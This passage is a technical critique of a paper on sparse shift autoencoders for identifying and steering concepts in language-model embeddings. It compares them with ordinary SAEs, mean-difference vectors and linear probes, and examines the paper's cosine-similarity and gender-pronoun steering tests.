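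The scores of 0.71 to 0.74 on the word datasets are close to what a complete mixture of two independent concepts would get. But a noisy feature for a single concept could get the same scores, so the MCC doesn't show whether the SSAE has learned mixtures. For a dataset with one labelled concept, the MCC also measures only the best-matching feature.

### An encoder as wide as the embedding

On Pythia-70M, the SSAE's code has 512 entries, as many as the embedding, whereas the theorem assumes one entry per varying concept. The word datasets have at most about 200 pairs.

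The sparsity limit allows a solution that learns no shared concepts. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, the network can reserve one column for each pair and reconstruct the training data perfectly with one non-zero entry per pair. The true code for BINARY needs 4/3 entries on average, so memorisation uses fewer. The ℓ1 norm doesn't exclude this solution either. For a pair that changes both gender and language, the memorised code's ℓ1 norm is the length of the combined shift, which is never more than the sum of the lengths of the two separate shifts. (This argument does not come from the paper.) Gradient descent may well find a better solution, but the sparsity limit alone does not force it to.

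The near-perfect MCC scores came from networks whose code size was set to the number of concepts. When Joshi and colleagues gave the code more entries than there were concepts, the MCC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four small word datasets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They say it is unclear whether the wider networks mix concepts more.

### Why ordinary SAEs mix concepts

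The revised version attributes much of the mixing to the SAE's encoder. An SAE computes its code in a single pass through a fixed encoder (amortised inference), whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. Joshi and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by O'Neill and colleagues, who found that the usual encoder, one linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity, cannot always compute the best sparse code, even when the correct dictionary (the set of decoder columns) is recoverable. On this account, the encoder mixes correlated concepts that a separate optimisation for each input would keep apart.

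*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), from the following month, suggests that the dictionary is the main problem. Shruti Joshi, one of its joint first authors, is also first author of the SSAE paper. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations with more concepts than dimensions. They then froze each SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that finds a sparse code for each input by repeated small corrections. Recovery hardly improved, though it should have improved a lot if the encoder were the main problem.

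With the true dictionary, FISTA produced codes that let a classifier reach about 97% accuracy on combinations of concepts absent from training, even with 10,000 concepts. So the solver worked, and the SAE's columns pointed in the wrong directions. A method without an encoder, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, reached an MCC of about 0.98 with 100 concepts once it had 1,000 samples, but only about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts.

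Choi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two explanations. They too kept trained dictionaries fixed and optimised the codes again. For a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 dictionary columns, nearly all of them correct, this raised the MCC of the codes from 0.83 to 0.98. With about 12,000 columns, most of them wrong, the MCC rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. A better encoder helps once the dictionary is good. But the codes also determine how the dictionary changes during training, so a poor encoder can be one reason the dictionary ends up wrong. When they computed the codes separately for each input throughout training, with two further changes for stability, they recovered both dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

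Nelson and colleagues gave their SAE a more expressive encoder that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data, its runs agreed almost perfectly. On real activations from Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the models they compared, but its dictionaries agreed less from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.86. They suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

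A fixed encoder works for the SSAE because A_V is assumed to be injective. This is a more basic reason than the one Joshi and colleagues give, which is that different pairs change different numbers of concepts. If A_V is injective, the affine encoder A_V⁺ computes every concept shift exactly, so a separate optimisation cannot improve on it. The sparsity limit is then needed only to find the right dictionary, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues also consider the main difficulty for SAEs. If more concepts vary than the embedding has dimensions, the SSAE's encoder loses this advantage and is weaker than an ordinary SAE's, because it has no thresholding step to set small activations to zero.

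## Experiments on steering, and the comparison with standard methods

A high MCC means that a learned factor tracks a concept, but steering depends on what changes when we add the factor's vector to an embedding. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of adding these vectors by comparing steered embeddings with known targets and by having a steered model write text.

### Steering towards a known target

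The first test uses held-out pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, such as an English word and its French translation. Joshi and colleagues add a decoder column to the embedding of the first text, z, and check whether the result is closer to the embedding of the second, z̃. They measure closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

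The revised version describes the measure in two ways: as the cosine between the steered embedding and z̃, and as the cosine between the steering vector and the true difference, z̃ − z. The choice makes a big difference. Suppose z = (10, 0, 0) and z̃ = (10, 1, 0). The second number is the concept we want to change, and the third is a concept that should stay the same. (This example does not come from the paper.)

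| Vector added | Steered embedding and target | Vector and true difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | – |
| (0, 1, 0), the right concept | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1, 1), both concepts | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0, 1), the wrong concept | 0.990 | 0.00 |
| (0, −1, 0), the right concept reversed | 0.980 | −1.00 |

If we compare embeddings, the score is already 0.995 without steering, and it is the same for a vector that changes both concepts equally. Even steering in the wrong direction scores 0.980, so a high score on this comparison means little unless we also know the score without steering. Comparing the steering vector with the true embedding difference separates these cases clearly, but it ignores the vector's length, which the user still has to choose. Real pairs also differ in small ways besides the chosen concept, so even a perfect steering vector would score below 1.

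Both versions of the paper plot the results without giving the values. In the first version, decoders with a higher MCC gave higher cosine similarities on Llama. In the revised version, the SSAE had higher cosine similarities than the baselines on every dataset, for both Gemma and Pythia. This includes the sycophancy data, where the SSAE had the lowest MCC of all six methods on Pythia.

The SSAE may score higher because it trains on difference vectors, while ordinary SAEs train on whole embeddings. If the score compares steering vectors with embedding differences, this gives the SSAE an advantage even if its columns don't each represent a single concept.

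### Transfer to other words

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the vector from English to French should be the same for every text. Joshi and colleagues tested this by learning the vector on words for professions and applying it to the household objects in LANG. They report, again in a plot, that the SSAE's vectors transferred better than the baselines'.

This check is useful because a vector that captured only something about professions would fail it. It is still a small step, since both lists contain short, translated words. The lists also differ less clearly than the description suggests, because the published sample of BINARY, one of the two sources for the vector, consists mostly of words for relatives and animals, such as "brother" and "bull", with few professions.

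Transfer alone also doesn't show that a vector encodes a single concept. A vector that mixed language and gender would still move "table" towards its French translation, and the added gender would barely affect the comparison of embeddings.

### Steering generated text

For the text test, Joshi and colleagues trained an SSAE on contrastive pairs from Bias in Bios and used labels to find the column for gender. They added this column at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and counted male and female words in the output. They compared the SSAE with GemmaScope, but the published samples come only from the SSAE, so readers cannot compare the side effects of the two methods.

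The instruction-tuned version of the model wrote three continuations of each prompt at each steering strength. The 12 prompts are about people in jobs that the test treats as stereotypically male. By the paper's count, one of the 36 continuations written without steering has more female words than male ones. The number rises to 25 at strength 1 and to all 36 at strength 2, then falls to 31 at strength 5.

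The prompt "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" shows what this effect looks like:

| Strength | More male words | More female words | Start of one continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | "complete his research" |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | "finish a paper" |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | "her research paper" |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | "her most recent project" |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | "sheathe the sun in silence" |

At strength 2, all three continuations are about a woman, but none fits the prompt, which needs a verb after "to". At strength 5, one continuation switches to Japanese and repeats the phrase "she, the physicist". The other 11 prompts end where "she" or "her" can come next, such as after "and" or "about", so this problem doesn't show up with them.

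The vector seems to work largely by making words for "she" and "her" more likely, as we would expect so close to the model's output, where an added vector acts almost directly on the scores of the next word. At strength 5, the steered model also uses the Chinese word for "she" in an otherwise English sentence about a doctor, so the direction is not tied to English. However, once the model has written "her", it would tend to keep referring to a woman even without further steering, so the later pronouns are weak evidence of a deeper change.

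Counting words also does not show whose gender changed. After "The doctor examined the patient and", several steered continuations make the patient a woman but do not specify the doctor's gender. At strength 0.5, one story about a female surgeon counts as male because her patient is a boy.

Bias in Bios may also be too easy a dataset. Critics have made this point about SHIFT, a different method that removes unwanted features from a classifier. The classifier had to tell nurses from professors after training on biographies in which gender and profession always went together. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training data gave 93.7% accuracy on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, compared with 93% for a classifier trained on unbiased data.

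This critique is not directly about SSAEs, but it suggests that a few words carry most of the gender information that matters in these biographies. That makes separating gender from profession much easier than, say, separating sycophancy from honest agreement.

### Wider encoders and other layers

One result complicates the paper's main argument that better identification of concepts leads to better steering. SSAEs with more entries than concepts had a lower MCC (for example, 0.75 instead of 0.99 on CORR), but their steering vectors had higher cosine similarities on all datasets. The authors conclude that a higher MCC does not always mean better steering, whereas the paper's first version emphasised that the two rose together.

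A wider network offers more columns to choose from, but chance alone explains little of the improvement. Among 512 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given target would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. However, a network that memorises its training pairs might have a column that is just the difference between "teacher" and "enseignant". This column would resemble many other differences between English and French, so it could score well without isolating language from everything else that distinguishes the two words. Training runs that memorised different pairs would also agree less, which would lower the MCC.

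This explanation is a guess, but the authors could test it by measuring how much each column changes the concepts that should stay fixed. Neither the MCC nor the cosine similarity measures this directly.

Joshi and colleagues also steered different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Cosine similarity was highest at the last layer, almost as high around layers 13 to 15, and lower in between. Other researchers have also found the middle layers good for steering. But if these scores compare whole embeddings, they are hard to compare across layers, because embeddings in some layers may be more similar even without steering.

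The middle layers deserve more attention. A change there passes through many more layers before it affects the output, so it might alter the content of a text without forcing a pronoun into the next position. The theoretical case for linearity is weaker in these layers, so evidence that steering works there would have to come from experiments rather than the proof.

### Mean-difference vectors and linear probes

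The revised version's baselines do not include mean-difference vectors, which the first version listed as a baseline without discussing how the SSAE compared with them. This is a serious omission, because the paper's own theory implies that they should do very well on clean pairs. If concept k shifts by λᵢ in pair i and nothing else changes, the average difference is

(1/n) Σ λᵢ a_k = λ̄ a_k

where a_k is the concept's true direction and λ̄ is the average shift. As long as λ̄ isn't zero, this is exactly the direction that the SSAE is trying to find, so the SSAE can at best match it.

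The cosine test also favours averaging. Scaling each difference in a set to length one and then taking the mean gives the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to that set. No SSAE column can beat this vector on the pairs that produced it, and the vector should be hard to beat on similar held-out pairs. The paper's tests on real data all use ready-made contrastive pairs, so Joshi and colleagues could have computed such averages with almost no extra work.

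Averaging fails when several concepts change and nobody knows which ones changed in each pair. In BINARY, gender and language each change in two thirds of the pairs. If every shift has size 1, the average difference is (2/3)a + (2/3)b, an equal mixture of the two concept directions a and b. In CORR, some pairs go from English to German and others from German to English, so their differences partly cancel. Someone would have to sort the pairs before averaging them, which the SSAE is meant to avoid. A good experiment would give both methods the same mixed pairs and measure how many labels averaging needs to match the SSAE.

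A linear probe has a different weakness. The best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one for changing it. Suppose two concepts have the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The probe w = (1, −0.75) reads the first concept perfectly, because w · a₁ = 1 and w · a₂ = 0. But

w = 1.56a₁ − 0.94a₂

so adding w to an embedding also changes the second concept by 60% as much as the first, in the opposite direction. So the probe's high MCC on sycophancy does not show that it is a clean steering vector.

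### Ordinary SAEs and steering benchmarks

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures steering more fully than pronoun counts or cosines do. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a language model judges each steered answer on whether it contains the target concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Each aspect gets 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

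An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a zero on any aspect brings the total to zero. The physicist's phrase "to her most recent project" would score well if only pronouns were counted, but it would probably lose points for fluency here. The main result of Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper is that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The revised SSAE paper cites AxBench in its introduction, but outperforming SAEs is not a demanding test if simpler methods already do so.

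Wang and colleagues used the same scoring to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by both properties. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with 500 or more active features per token.

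They then selected the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities when amplified. This improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Together with the SSAE's encoder-width result, this is a good reason to choose steering vectors by their effects on the output. Users of an SSAE could rank its columns the same way, without labels, but would still have to find out what each column does.

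*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering with one feature often changes several concepts. It trained SSAEs and ordinary SAEs on text from an artificial grammar with known concepts. Shruti Joshi co-wrote both this paper and the SSAE paper, so it is not an independent test of the SSAE.

Identifiability results exist for methods other than the SSAE. Nelson and colleagues proved that an SAE's directions and codes are nearly identifiable under an approximate version of the restricted isometry property. This property requires that combining any few columns roughly preserves lengths, as it would if the columns were perpendicular. They note that many steering methods rely on identifying concepts correctly.

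### The four methods side by side

| | Data | Guarantee | Evidence on steering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | Pairs that differ in one chosen concept | Exact direction if pairs are clean and concepts linear | Widely used, but absent from the revised paper's baselines | Clean pairs for every concept, almost no computation |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | None that the reading direction also steers cleanly | Lower cosine similarity than the SSAE, though often a higher MCC | Labels for every concept, little computation |
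| Ordinary SAE | Large amounts of unlabelled text | Only under further conditions on the directions | Simple baselines do better on AxBench | Expensive to train unless a public one exists, then thousands of features to interpret |
| SSAE | Pairs in which varied sets of concepts change | Recovery up to permutation and scaling under four assumptions | Higher cosine similarity than SAEs and probes, and a strong effect on pronouns | Minutes of training on small datasets, then columns to interpret |

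For a single, well-understood concept, the mean-difference vector is the natural first choice. For a change of language, for example, clean pairs are easy to write, and averaging them requires no sparsity limit or column selection. The SSAE is more attractive for someone who has many related pairs, does not know which concepts differ, and wants to discover several directions at once. The tests on real data do not cover this case, because each benchmark that supplies their pairs targets a known concept.

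Joshi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In the revised version, they write that they aimed for theoretical clarity and do not claim SSAEs are better in general. In the first version, they had called for tests on more complex data, for generated text, and for a better treatment of concepts with more than two values. The revised version adds generated text and more real datasets, but still treats multi-valued concepts as sets of two-way contrasts. They also warned in the first version that work on steering should avoid overclaiming safety, and that the SSAE needed further evaluation before use in AI safety research.
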